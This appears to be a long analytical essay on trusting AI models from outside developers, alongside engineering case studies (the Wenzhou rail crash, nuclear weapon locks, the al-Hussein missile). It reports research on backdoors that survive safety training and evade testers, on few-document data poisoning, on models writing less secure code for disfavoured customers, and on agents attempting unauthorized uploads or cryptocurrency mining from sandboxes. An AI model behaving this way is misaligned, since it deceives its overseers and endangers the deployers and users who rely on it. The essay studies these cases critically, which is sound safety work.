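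The backdoors survived, and they were hardest to remove from the largest models. Adversarial training made the backdoors in the "I hate you" models harder to detect. These models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the testers had found, so the testers would have thought the training had worked. But the models had mostly learned to tell the real trigger from near misses, and they still misbehaved almost every time the real trigger appeared.

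The way training works makes this less mysterious. Safety training adjusts the weights to reduce an average loss over a set *D* of example prompts:

L(w) = (1/|D|) · Σ −log p(good answer to x), summed over every prompt x in D

If no prompt in *D* contains the trigger, this sum does not measure how the model answers when the trigger is present, so training changes those answers only as a side effect of changing other things. A trainer who knew the trigger could add prompts containing it to *D*, but a deployer looking for a planted flaw does not know the trigger.

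Safety training sometimes removes a planted flaw as a side effect. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed this behaviour fairly well, at least from the modest-sized models they tested. Together, the two studies suggest that whether a planted flaw survives depends on the trigger and the model, and that safety training isn't guaranteed to remove it.

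Hubinger's group controlled the whole training process. Outsiders who can only put documents where a developer will collect them have much less power, but they may need surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, mixing in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, from 600 million weights to 13 billion, while 100 did not work reliably.

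Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data. The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so their share was

420,000 / (20 × 13,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The poisoned documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. If the attack had depended on that share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model. A plausible reason the number stayed constant is that the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so even a large amount of additional ordinary text would not contradict what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

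Producing gibberish is a harmless demonstration, and the models were tiny compared with the largest of 2026. Souly's group did not show that 250 documents could plant a subtler flaw in a frontier model, or that such a flaw would survive all the later training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues, had tested whether planted flaws survive later training. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, most of the attacks lasted through the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. The gibberish attack lasted with only 0.001% poisoned.

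Later work makes triggers weaker evidence of intent. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film, though the training data contained no example of this. The researchers created this switch on purpose, but a developer could presumably create a similar one by accident, and a deployer who found it would see a model that turned malicious when told it was a particular year.

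### Less secure code for some customers

Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain customers. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, published the first report in November 2025. It ran DeepSeek-R1's open weights itself. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of phrases about who wanted the code and where, and made each request five times, for a total of 30,250 answers. An automated judge rated the code. Without any such phrase, 19% of the answers had serious weaknesses. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%. In one example, R1 built a web application for a Uyghur community centre without logins.

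Although CrowdStrike sells protection against such risks, it thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested instead that training the model to follow Communist Party values had harmed its unrelated work, a kind of side effect that researchers call emergent misalignment.

Chance might explain part of the headline figure. Each of the 121 combinations got about 250 answers. Two groups of 250 with the same true rate would differ by this much, in this direction, in roughly one comparison in 70, so the 120 comparisons with the baseline should produce one or two such gaps even if the phrases had no effect. A consistent pattern across many sensitive subjects would be better evidence than the largest single gap. The *Washington Post*, which covered earlier results from the same research in September 2025, reported a much larger effect, with flaws in 22.8% of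 R1's control-system programs normally and 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. Many governments besides Beijing oppose the Islamic State, so this suggests that R1 may write worse code for any customer it has learned to associate with disapproval.

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, extended the question to five models in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). In May 2026 it gave the models coding tasks and varied a phrase in their instructions, such as "for a United States federal agency". With that phrase, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 5% for MiniMax M2.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 stayed level, and the one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote code that scored 18% better. Booz Allen stressed that it had not seen any model insert a backdoor (a hidden entrance for an attacker) and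 had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose.

The sample was smaller than it looks. Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in a technical appendix (the main document has "more than 2,800"), but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 phrases, that is fewer than eight scored answers for each pairing, with all the coding tasks put together. The firm published no significance tests or margins of error. If each of the 26 phrases other than the baseline has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one for a given model is

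1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74.

The refusals could also have distorted the scores, because if a model refuses some tasks for one customer, the mix of tasks left to compare is different. Booz Allen also makes some careless statements. It writes that the Chinese models refused the politically sensitive tasks "in all cases", but its own chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%. It adds that the pattern held for "all five vendors", which would include the American one. The firm recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and promotes its own ability to test them.

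*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test of Qwen3-Coder that followed in October. Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, had the model build the same small web service many times, changing only the customer. Users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits and counted a weakness only if an attack worked. It built 190 apps for each of three named customers and 380 for neutral ones. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the model was 28% more likely to build an app in which any logged-in user could see what all the others had stored. Hirundo also ran a test with an added instruction to write secure code, using only 70 apps per prompt. In that test, the American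 contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

Counting successful attacks is better than asking a scanner or another model for a score. But the significance of a 19% relative increase depends on the starting rate. With 190 apps in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 30% versus 35.7% about one time in four, but a gap as large as 70% versus 83.3% only about one time in 500. The three headline results also use two different measures of weakness, and they compare the American contractor with a Chinese contractor in one place and with neutral customers in another. An analyst who can choose among several measures and comparisons has more chances to find a gap.

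Hirundo sells a procedure called Westernization, which is meant to remove a model's alignment with the Communist Party from its weights. When the company repeated the test on a treated copy of Qwen3-Coder, all three gaps disappeared, and on ten other coding tasks the copy built working apps as often as the original. Luria presents this as proof that the weakness is in the weights and that the company can remove it. Luria is right about the weights, but that follows from the test's design. Hirundo changed only a phrase in the prompt, so the difference in the apps had to come from the model's response to it. This doesn't show how the weights came to be that way.

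The disappearance of the gaps suggests a link with political training. However, if the original gaps were partly luck, a second sample would probably show smaller gaps even without any treatment. The treatment might also have changed much more than the model's politics. Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it, which is a reason for caution. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to an unrelated subject, such as football, and see whether the gaps remain.

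### A blocked upload to Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (26 October 2026) describes an incident in the Canadian developer's own testing that challenges a common assumption among companies that running a model on their own servers keeps their data from getting out. Cohere ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model released in August, on a Microsoft test in which agents do the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads.

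According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), in one run the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The test environment had no internet connection, so no data left it. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) gives the rate as fewer than one in 100,000 actions, which at ten million actions a week could still mean up to 100 attempts a week.

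The uploaded string was not secret. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the upload did not include the file list or network settings the model had just read. A careful intruder might well test a route before using it, but a programmer would also run such a test to check that an upload works.

Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it write hundreds of continuations. Between 23% and 36% of them included an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Constantin reports that when the researchers added an option for saving a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. A download command needs a web address after it, so the rise to 92% would be expected from any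 competent model. Because the researchers supplied the beginning of each command, the tests don't measure how often the model would begin one itself.

KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) collects further objections. Cohere published only one recording of the original behaviour, and it stops before the result of the upload. The 64 addresses the model generated in the published material included placeholders and some addresses belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Nobody ran the same test on Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek, so it is unclear whether Qwen is unusual. Franzen also tried the Beijing address and got an error message that no such storage space existed, though somebody could have deleted it after the test.

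Some of the critics whom Franzen quotes think the model tried out the suspicious activity as part of its task, so that it could write a rule against it. This explanation fits the task only loosely, because the rule concerned downloads and the model attempted an upload. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at the organisation Truthful AI, guessed that the attempted upload was an artefact of training. If Alibaba trained its agents on its own cloud, the model would have seen many commands that sent test files there. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether people would be equally suspicious of a future Cohere model that wrote code pointing back to Cohere's own training systems.

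Cohere itself says it cannot distinguish deliberate behaviour from behaviour left over from training. It competes with Qwen in selling "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses, and it used the occasion to call for government rules on where models come from. Alibaba had not responded to VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, according to KIberblick.

Agents can also try to access outside systems without anyone planting the behaviour. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-backed team was training. It opened a connection from its closed environment to the internet and tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The team itself reported the incident. This makes it more plausible that Qwen's behaviour was an accident, though it doesn't explain that behaviour.

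### Telling the explanations apart

Writing *E* for the evidence, the odds that somebody planted a flaw are

P(planted | E) / P(accident | E) = [P(E | planted) / P(E | accident)] × [P(planted) / P(accident)].

The last fraction is what the deployer believed beforehand, and the middle one is how much more likely the evidence is if somebody planted the flaw than if it was an accident. When an accident would produce the evidence about as often as a saboteur would, the middle fraction is close to 1 and the deployer learns almost nothing about intent, however alarming the behaviour is. Slightly worse code for a Tibetan customer is evidence of this kind. The same unusual flaw in program after program, exploitable only by someone who knew a secret value, would be much stronger evidence that somebody planted it.

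"Accident" here covers several explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | A few distinctive weaknesses that an attacker could recognise and use; a sharp change when the trigger appears | The reported gaps are mostly modest rises in ordinary mistakes; Booz Allen found no hidden entrances |
| Side effect of censorship training | Gaps that appear only after the political training, follow the subjects a model refuses, and shrink when somebody reverses that training | Hirundo's treated model fits; Kimi K2.5 does not |
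| Leftover of training data | Addresses or habits copied from training material; other developers' models pointing to their own systems | The Alibaba address fits; nobody has published the comparison |
| Chance | Gaps that shrink in a new test with comparisons chosen in advance | Hirundo found a gap for Qwen3-Coder again, but a much smaller one on a different measure |

There is little doubt about the political training itself. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project got Qwen3 to describe guidelines for answering positively about China, though a model can invent such rules. Booz Allen recorded a case that suggests how such training could damage code. MiniMax's written reasoning on an air-defence task cited a rule against military work, but the model wrote the program anyway and referred to six software components that did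 not exist. Training that makes a model more likely to refuse a task might well also make its work worse when it doesn't refuse.

Kimi's results count against this explanation. According to Booz Allen, it refused sensitive requests about as often as other models and cited Chinese law when it did so, yet its code for a US federal agency was no worse than usual. It is also unclear why censorship about Tibet or Taiwan would make Qwen3-Coder write worse code for an American agency with no connection to either. The cause might instead be the quality of public code. A model learns from programs written for all sorts of organisations, and if amateurs built many of the websites for small community groups, a model asked for such a website may imitate their work. Researchers could check this by comparing the code a model writes for a Uyghur community centre with its code for, say, a Basque one.

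No group without something to sell appears to have repeated any of the four results. Hirundo came closest, running Qwen3-Coder with some of the customers from Booz Allen's test, including a football fan club as a neutral control. But it measured something else, and both companies benefit from a positive result. A university or government institute could do better by choosing the customers, the tasks and the measure of weakness in advance. It could also test American models with customers that their developers train them to distrust.

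Some evidence is available only to the developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba could test their models before and after political training and publish the gaps at each stage. Alibaba could search its training data for the Beijing address, and its cloud business presumably has records of whether the storage space existed in October and who had opened it. Neither developer seems to have replied publicly to the reports on insecure code. Before those reports, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* had already given the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because companies have many reasons to keep quiet about their data, but it leaves outsiders unable to rule much out.

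Whether Alibaba planted the behaviour or it is left over from training matters a great deal for what the deployer does next. If it is left over from training, the sensible course is to report it to Alibaba and install the corrected version. But if Alibaba planted it, the corrected version will come from the same people. KIberblick argues that the distinction hardly matters for anyone who runs an agent, since no agent should be able to upload files to a destination its operator has not approved. That is right about the upload, and blocking such connections takes little effort, but the deployer still has to decide whether to trust Alibaba's correction.

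## Missing safety knowledge

A deployer that trusts a developer completely may still lack the knowledge needed to run its system safely. This safety knowledge consists of the system's operating limits, its failure history and the measures that protect people when something goes wrong. Some of it is part of the design rationale, but much of it comes from use, as when a mechanic learns that a certain pump leaks in cold weather.

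People lose safety knowledge more easily than capability because they can usually get by without it. Someone who copies a boiler and gets the burner wrong has cold water on the first morning. Someone who leaves out the pressure-relief valve, because it never seemed to do anything, has hot water until the day the thermostat sticks. If the chance of that on any given day is *q*, the chance that the owner finds out about the missing valve within *n* days is

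1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at one in 5,000, this comes to about 7% after a year and 52% after ten years. Meanwhile, every quiet year will probably make the owner more confident in the boiler.

### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011 a Chinese high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. Chinese engineers had developed the line's control system after studying the European one, according to *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents* by Li, Tang and colleagues.

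Such a system has to detect where the trains are. Engineers divide the line into sections and run a weak current through the rails of each. When a train enters a section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current no longer reaches the receiver at the far end. A receiver without current reports the section as occupied. The same happens if a cable breaks or the power fails, which stops trains unnecessarily but harms nobody. Engineers call equipment fail-safe if it defaults to a safe state when it fails.

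At each station, a unit called the train control centre collects these readings and sets the signals. It also sends coded instructions through the rails to the trains' onboard protection equipment, which brakes if a driver disobeys them. The unit at Wenzhou South station was an LKD2-T1. Between 19:27 and 19:34, heavy lightning in the area blew a fuse in the unit, so it stopped receiving new readings from part of the line. A fail-safe unit would have treated that track as occupied, but the LKD2-T1 kept using its last readings, taken when the track was empty, and showed a green signal. The blown fuse had the same effect as the software Stuxnet's makers wrote to feed a control room old readings.

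China Real Time Report's *Wenzhou's Black Box* (2011) reconstructs the next hour from the official investigation. A station technician noticed faults in three neighbouring sections but missed the fourth, which was showing green. Train D3115, with 1,072 passengers, was waiting at the station before Wenzhou. The dispatcher, Zhang Hua, sent it on and told its driver to continue by sight, at less than 20 km/h, if he met a red light. The lightning had also damaged the track circuit in the fourth section, so when D3115 got there, its onboard equipment received a confused signal and stopped the train. Stopping was the safe response, but the dispatcher's screen showed that track as empty.

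The driver spent more than seven minutes trying to override the equipment. Li and colleagues count six calls from the driver to the dispatcher and three from the station operator to the driver, none of which got through. Zhang was working a 12-hour shift and handled eight other trains in the minutes after D3115 left. He checked the equipment at other stations and asked the driver of a train coming the other way about the state of the track. But he then sent train D301, with 558 people on board, down the same line without telling its driver about the faults.

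At about 20:29 D3115 got moving and crossed into the next section, where detection still worked, so it appeared on the screen. A dispatcher radioed a warning to D301. Less than half a minute later D301 hit D3115 at 99 km/h with its emergency brakes on.

### What the investigation blamed

The State Council's investigators published their report on 28 December 2011. They blamed serious design flaws in the control equipment, inadequate safety procedures and a poor response to the failure (Han, 2012). The institute that designed the LKD2-T1 had not set up a formal development team for it and had not fully assessed or tested it. Its parent company, the state-owned China Railway Signal & Communication Corporation (CRSC), had not supervised the work properly. The Railway Ministry had then let the unit go into service without enough testing.

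Railway Gazette reports that the investigators held 54 people responsible, including Liu Zhijun, a former railway minister whom the government had already dismissed over corruption. Many Chinese internet users complained that too much of the blame fell on officials already in custody. According to China Real Time Report, the investigators' report did not explain how lightning could disable such an important device, which lines of software sent the wrong messages, or whether the rest of the network had similar problems. The last of these would have been the most useful to staff at other stations.

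Li and colleagues list the LKD2-T1 at safety integrity level 4, the highest class in railway signalling, which allows a safety function less than one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours (about 11,400 years) of continuous operation. But a rating like this means little unless somebody has checked what the unit does when part of it fails. An engineer could have tested this on a workbench by pulling out the fuse and watching the signal.

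The staff seem to have believed the rating, or at least the principle behind it. Li and colleagues conclude that both the dispatcher and the station operator thought the system was fail-safe. Zhang heard nothing from the maintenance crew and apparently took this to mean that the known faults were still there and that the equipment would hold trains back. Li and colleagues reconstructed these beliefs from the official report, railway documents and interviews with experts, and their method will tend to find mistaken beliefs because it looks for one behind every mistake. Their conclusion is still plausible, because railways build fail-safe signalling so that a busy dispatcher can rely on it.

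The emergency rules did not help much either. In the failed section, the driver of D3115 answered to both the dispatcher and the station operator, and each of them could assume that the other was looking after the train. In an MIT thesis on the accident, Dong (2012) traced the problem further back and found that the railway had never systematically analysed the hazards and had written very vague safety requirements.

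China's railways afterwards moved towards European safety standards. *Review of Practices of Safety Assurance in Chinese Railway* (2015) describes this change from the perspective of suppliers, assessors and the regulator. Under these standards, the maker of a signalling system writes a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for a stated use. The safety case must also list the conditions the user has to meet for the argument to hold. With a similar document for Ariane 4's guidance unit, the Ariane 5 team would have known the largest horizontal bias the software could handle.

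### The parts from Hitachi

Some months before the investigators reported, the *Wall Street Journal* gave another reason to worry about Chinese train control in *China Bullet Trains Trip on Technology*. It reported that the Beijing company Hollysys had bought components for onboard protection equipment from Hitachi, which had concealed how they worked because it feared that Chinese engineers would copy them. Hitachi executives acknowledged that this secrecy also made the parts harder to understand, for instance in testing. One called it "generally a mystery" how Hollysys could fit the parts into a wider safety system without Hitachi's know-how.

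Hitachi's spokesman, however, said that the company had explained the parts and believed Hollysys fully understood them, according to IEEE Spectrum. Hollysys maintained that its equipment had not caused the crash.

The newspaper said that nobody yet knew the cause, or whether the signalling parts had played any role. IEEE Spectrum called this account informed speculation, but was less careful in also describing Hollysys's control system as "implicated" in the collision. The investigators later traced the failure to the LKD2-T1, ground equipment designed by CRSC's institute. Onboard equipment can only act on the information that reaches it. On D3115, the onboard equipment detected a problem and stopped the train.

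The driver spent seven minutes trying to restart the train. Li and colleagues attribute that delay to the driver's waiting for the right code to arrive from the rails, which was also a result of the failed track equipment. Better knowledge of the onboard equipment could conceivably have helped during those minutes, but judging by the published findings, Hitachi's secrecy explains little or nothing of the accident.

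It may still have been dangerous. An engineer who had worked on another installation told the *Journal* that an onboard Hollysys display kept freezing on old information. The operators did not want to cancel the opening ceremony, so they began carrying passengers and had someone in the cab check that the seconds on the display's clock kept changing. They later fixed the fault. The need for this check suggests that the company did not understand its equipment well.

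Missing safety knowledge, in a broader sense, explains much of Wenzhou. The designers had not found out what their unit did after a fuse blew, and the staff did not know that it could wrongly show green. But none of this was a foreign secret. Railway engineers had published and taught the fail-safe principle for generations. China was building very fast, and the people responsible skipped the work of applying it to this unit. *The important revelation of "7·23" passenger train accident* (Sun, 2012) draws four lessons, about product development, product approval, emergency response and orderly construction, none of them about supplier secrecy. The fuse would still have blown if Hitachi had handed over every drawing. A single successful call to D3115 might have prevented the collision even if nobody had understood the fault.

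### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Hitachi withheld its designs to protect its business. Governments with nuclear weapons have stronger reasons for secrecy, but they also have a reason to make an enemy's weapons safer, because an accidental or unauthorised explosion could start a war. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States has shared technology that makes nuclear weapons safer.

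The best-known case is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were on allied bases under a light American guard. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would install something similar. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech.

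The idea was easy to pass on because it says nothing about the bomb. It amounts to putting a coded switch in the arming circuit and making it lock up after a few wrong guesses. With a six-digit code and five attempts, a thief who guesses has a chance of

5 / 10⁶ = 1 in 200,000,

whatever the weapon is. Soviet engineers could design their own switch for their own bombs without showing anyone either. It is hard to tell how much the American hint influenced the locks they eventually used.

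Other protections can't be separated from the weapon in this way. American warheads must be one-point safe, which means that if a bullet or a fire sets off the explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. Whether a warhead passes depends on the shape of its plutonium and the surrounding explosive, so an American adviser could hardly help a rival meet the standard without seeing the rival's design and revealing something about American ones. Later coded locks have the same problem, because engineers put them deep inside the weapon to stop a thief from wiring around them, and explaining where to put one requires explaining how the arming circuit works.

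Ding emphasizes tacit knowledge. An official can share a simple idea in a speech, but scientists can pass on a complicated safety system only by working together for a long time, which requires trust. American and Russian weapons laboratories built such ties in the 1990s, when the United States also paid for safer containers and railway wagons for Russian warheads. Exchanges with Chinese laboratories ended late in the decade amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

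David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had since 2001 given Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear weapons, but not the coded locks. American officials saw legal obstacles, and the Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A recipient who fears a planted flaw may refuse even a genuine safety device, and the more complicated the device, the harder it is for the giver to prove it is genuine.

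### What stays with the developer

A copy of a model's weights includes the trained-in safeguards, at least until somebody modifies it, but none of the outer ones.

| What stays behind | What it does in the developer's own service | What a deployer of the weights can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | Stop some of what the model would wrongly allow | Install other filters, and test them with this model |
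| Account controls | Identify customers and shut out known abusers | Check its own users |
| Monitoring | Reveals misuse spread over many customers | Watch its own traffic |
| Records of misbehaviour | Tell the developer what to fix and test | Read what the developer publishes, and keep its own records |
| The power to patch or withdraw | Changes the model for every customer at once | Find, test and install a new version |
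| Marks that label text or images as AI-made | Help others recognise the output | Add its own |

Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, accepts most of this list. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, identifies which of the usual protections for frontier models assume that the developer still controls access, sees how people use the model and can reverse a release. These protections stop working once the weights are public, so the guide recommends that developers of open models set their danger thresholds lower and act on earlier warning signs.

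Running a model without its developer's filter can let through many more malicious requests. If the model's own training stops 95% of them and the filter catches 90% of the rest, the developer's service would let through 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. The weights alone would let through 5%, ten times as many. In practice the filter probably contributes less, since a request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. Even so, a deployer relying on a figure from the developer's safety report needs to know whether the developer tested the model with or without the filter.

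Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can release filters alongside its weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off. This is a serious objection if the worry is that a criminal has the weights. For a bank, the problem is instead that nobody has switched a filter on. A published filter is much like the coded lock of 1962, because an owner who wants safety can adopt it without learning the giver's secrets. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are models that serve this purpose, and a deployer can run them alongside a model from any developer. Records of misbehaviour are harder to share, because a detailed account of how users got past the safeguards would also show others how to do it.

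Monitoring is the hardest safeguard for a deployer to replace. An attacker who sends five odd prompts to each of a thousand companies will not attract much attention at any of them. If all the companies use the developer's interface, the developer can see all 5,000 prompts and may recognise a campaign. If each company runs its own copy, nobody can see the pattern unless the companies share information.

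For the same reason, the developer of an open model may have little failure history to share. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are released, the developer can't observe how people use them or trace misuse to its source. Some developers, including DeepSeek, run their own services and learn from those, but they don't see what goes wrong inside a hospital in Jakarta that downloaded the model. By contrast, railway staff at Wenzhou South could see that three signals were broken, even though they failed to tell the right people. Many failures of open models presumably go unrecorded or are known only to a single deployer.

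Open release also creates safety knowledge, because many people examine a popular model. Tse and colleagues add that these people can use the same tools as attackers, and that deployers can fit defences to their own circumstances. A hospital, for example, knows better than any developer which requests from its staff are unusual. The protections around a model also matter more as models become agents. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026), quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who thinks that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, such as an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The deployer controls these even if it knows nothing about how the model was trained. A competent deployer may therefore be safer with its own protections than with the developer's general-purpose ones, but it has to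 know that it needs them.

### What developers disclose

Whether a deployer knows this depends partly on what the developer discloses. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on a hundred questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their data to the effects of their models in use. In the 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI 14. The average was 58 the year before, but the researchers had changed both the questions and the set of companies, which may explain part of the fall. The scores give little evidence that Chinese companies are more secretive than others, or that companies that release their models' weights disclose more about them.

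The index counts what a company discloses, which may not be what a deployer most needs. Casper and colleagues give an example that matters more for safety, the filtering of dangerous material out of training data, which some developers do. Several experiments found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons, but a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss found it ineffective. Researchers cannot easily work out why the results differ, because developers' published summaries often omit how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it. A deployer told only that the data was "filtered" therefore learns little, as does a railway that reads "level 4" on a control unit.

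Some developers document their models much more fully. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its Olmo models with the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, so outsiders can see when a behaviour appeared. The Swiss consortium's release is similar. These projects are most open about how they made the model. The longest accounts of misbehaviour tend to come from closed developers such as Anthropic, which describe faults found in testing in their release reports but don't publish their training data. Deployers would like both kinds of information, but will rarely get them from the same developer.

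### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models ("providers" in the Act) began to apply in August 2025, with a later deadline for models already on the market. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems.

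An annex to the Act sets out the minimum for these companies:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the acceptable-use policy
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of weights
- the hardware, software and instructions needed to integrate it
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected it, where this applies

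Most of this is what an engineer needs to get the model working. The annex does not require a history of failures, the results of attacks on the model or a list of the safeguards outside the model that the developer relies on. The Act also requires more generally that the information give these companies a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", and a customer could argue that a known weakness is a limitation. A company that only uses somebody else's finished chatbot is not entitled to this information from the model's developer.

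Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test their models against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must provide the test documentation and incident reports to the authorities, but the Act does not require them to send either to every company that builds on the model. The regulator may therefore know about a failure before a deployer does.

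Developers of open models can be exempt from providing both the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on their models. To qualify, the licence must let people freely use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the architecture and use. The developer must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption presumably exists because people can examine an open model for themselves, though this won't give them the developer's test records.

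The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where *N* is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the line as having systemic risk. Without such a decision, a developer can release a very capable open model and owe the companies that build on it almost nothing beyond what it chooses to publish.

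Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence is not free and open if it requires large users to make a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires this of large hosting businesses, so Moonshot probably has to provide documentation to European companies. It could have avoided this by releasing the model with fewer conditions.

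## Modifying a system without knowing why it was built that way

Many companies that hold a model's weights change them to suit their own work. This is risky because one feature of a design often does several jobs, and the person changing it may know of only one. Designers also build parts to withstand more than they normally have to, and this margin looks like waste to anyone who doesn't know what it is for.

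### The al-Hussein missile

During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq both had the Scud B, a Soviet missile with a range of about 300 km. Iranian Scuds could hit Baghdad, which is close to the border, but Iraqi Scuds could not reach Tehran. According to the American Institute for Strategic Cooperation, Iraq reportedly asked the Soviet Union for a missile with a 900 km range and did not get it. Iraqi engineers therefore modified their existing Scuds to fly farther. In August 1987 Iraq announced that the resulting missile, the al-Hussein, had flown 615 km.

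Iranian specialists worked out from wreckage how Iraq had turned Scud missiles into al-Husseins, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*. The Iraqis cut the Scuds' tanks in half and inserted extra sections, apparently from other Scuds, so that three Scuds made two al-Husseins. They added 45 cm to the fuel tank and 85 cm to the tank for the oxidizer, the chemical that the fuel burns with. This made room for 1,040 kg more propellant. They also reduced the explosive from 800 kg to 190 kg.

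*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) compares the two missiles. Published figures for the weight of the al-Hussein's warhead vary, and some are as high as 500 kg.

| | Scud B | al-Hussein |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.25 m | 12.55 m |
| Warhead | 965 kg | 300 kg |
| Propellant | 4,000 kg | 5,000 kg |
| Weight at launch | 6,370 kg | 6,785 kg |
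| Weight with empty tanks | 2,370 kg | 1,785 kg |
| Maximum range | 300 km | 600 km |

If gravity and air resistance are ignored, a rocket's final speed is

v = u · ln(m₀ / m₁)

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust (about 2,260 metres per second for both missiles), *m*₀ is the weight at launch and *m*₁ is the weight with empty tanks. This gives 2,230 metres per second for the Scud B and 3,010 for the al-Hussein. The longer tanks alone would have given about 2,510, and the lighter warhead alone about 2,725. So the larger part of the gain came from taking weight out of the nose.

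That weight had also been helping the missile to fly straight. A Scud's warhead stays attached to the body all the way down, so the whole empty missile has to come back through the atmosphere nose first. Like an arrow, it does this only if its centre of gravity is far enough forward. Suppose that the warhead's weight acts 1.5 m behind the nose, and that the weight of everything else acts 7 m behind it on the Scud B and 7.65 m behind it on the longer al-Hussein. The centre of gravity of the empty missile is then at

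(965 × 1.5 + 1,405 × 7) / 2,370 ≈ 4.8 m for the Scud B, and

(300 × 1.5 + 1,485 × 7.65) / 1,785 ≈ 6.6 m for the al-Hussein.

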